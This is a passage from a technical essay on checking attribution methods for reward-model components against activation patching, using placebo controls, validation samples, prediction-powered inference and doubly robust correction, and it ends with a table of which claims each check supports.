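Some changes can't matter because of the network's structure, such as patching the last MLP at any token before the final one. A *positive control* instead uses a change that must matter, such as patching that MLP at the final token when its attributions on the two responses differ. If the measured effect is zero, the patching code probably has a bug. This control would show whether mismatched lengths explain the near-zero effects of late MLPs in Skywork.

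The analyst can test associations across responses much as with 1975 earnings. A feature in layer 20 can't influence anything in layer 5, so its estimated "effect" on a layer-5 value, such as the residual stream's projection onto w, should be close to zero after the usual adjustments for length and topic. If it isn't, the responses with and without the feature still differ in some way. As with earnings, adjusting for the layer-5 value too may be enough to correct that.

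These placebo tests are better than an economist's in one respect, because the analyst can confirm that a change has no effect by making it, instead of arguing that it can't have one. But passing a placebo test is weak evidence that a reading gets the size of real effects right, since a reading that doubles every true effect will still give zero wherever the true effect is zero.

### Agreement among several readings

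Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace much of the disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as the reference input and the path from the reference to the actual input.

Methods may agree because they perform nearly the same calculation. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes credit backward through a network, is equivalent in certain simple networks to multiplying each input by its gradient. Running both on such a network would add no evidence. Different methods can also miss the same thing, as direct attribution and the gradient did for component A in the three-component example.

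Disagreement between readings is more useful than agreement, because it can show that a reading is wrong without any patching. If two readings estimate the same quantity and differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one of them must be off by more than the tolerance. If they estimate different quantities, the difference can also be informative. For example, the gradient estimate minus the direct attribution approximates how later components respond. If direct attribution predicts a drop of 1 point and the gradient predicts 0.3, later components probably offset about 0.7 points, and the analyst shouldn't use direct attribution to predict the effect of an ablation.

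### A validation sample, step by step

The checks so far give reasons to expect or doubt that a reading agrees with an intervention, while a validation sample measures how well they agree. For example, an analyst might want to use a gradient estimate for Skywork's 64 sublayers on the 695 preference pairs that Nadaf used.

1. Define the cases. Here they are all 44,480 combinations of a sublayer and a pair, with the patch applied at the final token.
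2. Choose a tolerance and an acceptable failure rate before running any patches. They might be 0.2 reward points and 5 percent.
3. Compute the reading for every case. Within each pair, sort the sublayers by the absolute size of the reading and divide them into four bands of 16.
4. Draw 15 cases at random from each band, using a different pair for each of the 60 draws.
5. Run the 60 patches, record the scores at high numerical precision, and subtract the reading from each measured effect.
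6. Count every error larger than the tolerance as a failure, and report the failures in each band.

At the speed of Nadaf's code, patching all 44,480 cases would take about 350 GPU-hours. Direct attribution would take about 2, and the 60 patches would take half an hour. Patching every sublayer on a single pair would also take half an hour, but patching one sublayer on each of 60 pairs gives much more evidence about the other 635 pairs.

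If none of the 60 patches fails, the analyst can be 95 percent confident that the overall failure rate is below about 5 percent. If the true rate were 5 percent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 percent. One failure would raise the limit to 7.7 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes 299 patches without a failure, or about 2.3 hours. For a single band, the limit is 18 percent after 15 patches without a failure.

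This calculation holds only if the draws are independent. If sixty sublayers were patched on the same pair, anything unusual about that pair would affect all of them, and the results would not show how the failure rate varies between pairs.

#### Why low readings belong in the sample

Patching a shortlist exposes components whose readings were too high but, as Kramár and colleagues point out, misses those left off the list because their readings were too low. If every pair had three of these missed sublayers, as Skywork's helpfulness pair did for direct attribution, 60 random draws from all 64 sublayers would include at least one 94 percent of the time. With one per pair, the chance would be 61 percent.

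Random draws are less suitable for finding a handful of important neurons among hundreds of thousands. In that case, the analyst can patch random subsets of the low-ranked neurons, using the check that Kramár and colleagues devised. Interactions between neurons bias this check, and under a simple model, the bias grows with the share of neurons patched at once. Smaller subsets should therefore reduce the bias, but they take longer to cover every neuron.

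If the check includes low readings and most sublayers have effects smaller than 0.2 points, a reading that always returned zero would pass nearly every comparison. The analyst should therefore score an always-zero reading on the same patches. A useful reading must do clearly better than this baseline, especially in the top band.

Zhang and colleagues tested the closest precedent, but they used their random sample to correct gradient estimates, not to decide whether to accept them. Samples of 32 or 64 components worked better than samples of 16, but 128 gave no consistent further improvement. In Gemma, sampling without bands worked about as well, so bands may be less important for measuring the typical error than for covering every range of readings.

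### Correcting an average with a few patches

A reading that fails the test can still be useful for estimating an average effect. Let g_i be the reading for case i, Δ_i its patching effect, N the number of cases and n the number that the analyst patches at random. The corrected estimate is

mean effect ≈ (1/N) Σ g_i + (1/n) Σ (Δ_j − g_j)

where the first sum covers all cases and the second only the patched ones. Suppose that a component's readings average 0.80 points over 695 pairs. On 25 randomly chosen pairs, the patching effects are on average 0.30 lower than the readings. The estimated mean effect is then 0.50.

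Using the readings can make the estimate much more precise. If the effects have a standard deviation of 1 point across pairs and the reading's errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the 25 patches alone. Matching that precision without the readings would take about 130 patches.

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. They use it when true measurements are expensive and a model can predict them cheaply, for example to estimate house prices from satellite images. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any prediction formula fixed in advance, even a poor one. A poor reading makes the estimate less precise.

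It can even make the estimate less precise than the patches alone. In a formula that Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, discuss, this happens, when only a small share of cases is patched, if

Var(g) > 2 Cov(Δ, g)

A reading that is always three times the true effect meets this condition because its errors vary twice as much as the effects, even though it ranks every case perfectly. Multiplying every reading by a constant λ solves this, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes. In this example, λ = 1/3 removes the error, and λ = 0 would ignore the readings.

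With the best λ and few patches relative to the number of cases, readings reduce the variance by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between reading and effect. Of the two robot-control models, GR00T has a correlation of 0.946, so adding readings would give about the same variance as using nine or ten times as many patches without them. In π0.5, where the correlation is 0.089, readings would reduce the variance by less than 1 percent.

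#### The link to doubly robust estimation

The doubly robust estimators in the job-training studies have the same structure. Imbens and Xu describe one as a model of the outcome plus a correction, which averages the model's errors after weighting them by the propensity score. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) shows that prediction-powered estimators belong to this family. In a reward model, the reading takes the place of the outcome model, and the propensity score is the probability π_j that the analyst patches case j:

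mean effect ≈ (1/N) [ Σ g_i + Σ (Δ_j − g_j)/π_j ]

The weights matter whenever cases in different bands have different chances of selection. Suppose 200 cases have high readings and 800 have low ones, and the analyst patches 30 of each. The average error Δ − g is −0.5 in the high band and +0.2 in the low band. A simple average of the 60 errors is −0.15, but weighting each band by its share of the cases gives the correct average, 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.06.

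Here the analyst chose the probabilities, so they are known exactly and unconfoundedness holds by design. The estimated average is therefore unbiased even if the reading is badly wrong. An economist, by contrast, has to estimate the propensity score and hope that no unrecorded difference affected who took part.

Two mistakes would undo this advantage. One is tuning the reading on the same patches later used to correct it. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping, and in their test on house prices it made the confidence intervals too narrow. Direct attribution and plain gradient estimates avoid the problem because nobody fits them to patching results. But an analyst who changes a reading after it fails validation needs a new random sample to test the new version. The other mistake is dropping patches because their results look implausible, which makes selection depend on the outcome and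 biases even the average of the remaining patches.

The correction fixes only the average, so the analyst can't tell from it which of the 695 readings are wrong. Similarly, the estimate of the training program's average effect was good, but the estimates for individual trainees were poor.

### What each kind of claim needs

A reading must be more accurate to produce a complete ranking than to produce a shortlist. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the ranking of attention heads by gradient estimate with their ranking by patching effect. The correlation ranged from 0.35 in Pythia-410M to 0.72 on factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B. If there are no ties, the gradient estimate put between 68 and 86 percent of head pairs in the same order as patching did.

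Claims that a component has no effect are the hardest to support. A component that has an effect may still give a reading near zero because of saturation, cancellation or a route through later components. Even a patching effect of zero doesn't rule out a backup component that becomes active only when another component fails.

In the table, "tested" means researchers have compared the reading with interventions, and "inference" means the advice follows from the mathematics or from results in other kinds of models.

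| Claim | Does a reading suffice? | Check needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| This component is worth patching | Yes, using a gradient estimate for heads and neurons. Direct attribution can miss early layers. | Also patch some low-ranked components at random | Tested in language models; inference for reward models |
| This component matters more than that one | Only as a provisional ranking | Patch the leading candidates and any close calls | Tested in language models; inference for reward models |
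| This component raises the score | Only if the reading is well above the tolerance | Count wrong signs in a validation sample | Mixed test results outside reward models; inference for reward models |
| Its average effect is this large | Yes, after correction | Add the mean error from a random sample of patches | Proven statistics; use in reward models is inference |
| Its effect on this response is this large | Not in general, though a direct calculation works at the last MLP if it includes normalization | Patch that response | Exact at the last MLP; gradient errors elsewhere tested in language models |
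| It has no effect | No | Patch it alone, then together with the components it might back up | Hidden backups found in GPT-2 small; inference for reward models |
| This edit will change the reward by this much | Yes, for edits to the final hidden state or the head, with normalization included | Elsewhere, make the edit and rerun the model | Exact for a linear head |
| This edit will remove a bias and do no other harm | No | Test the edited model on new responses | Tested in reward models, where results differed by type of bias |
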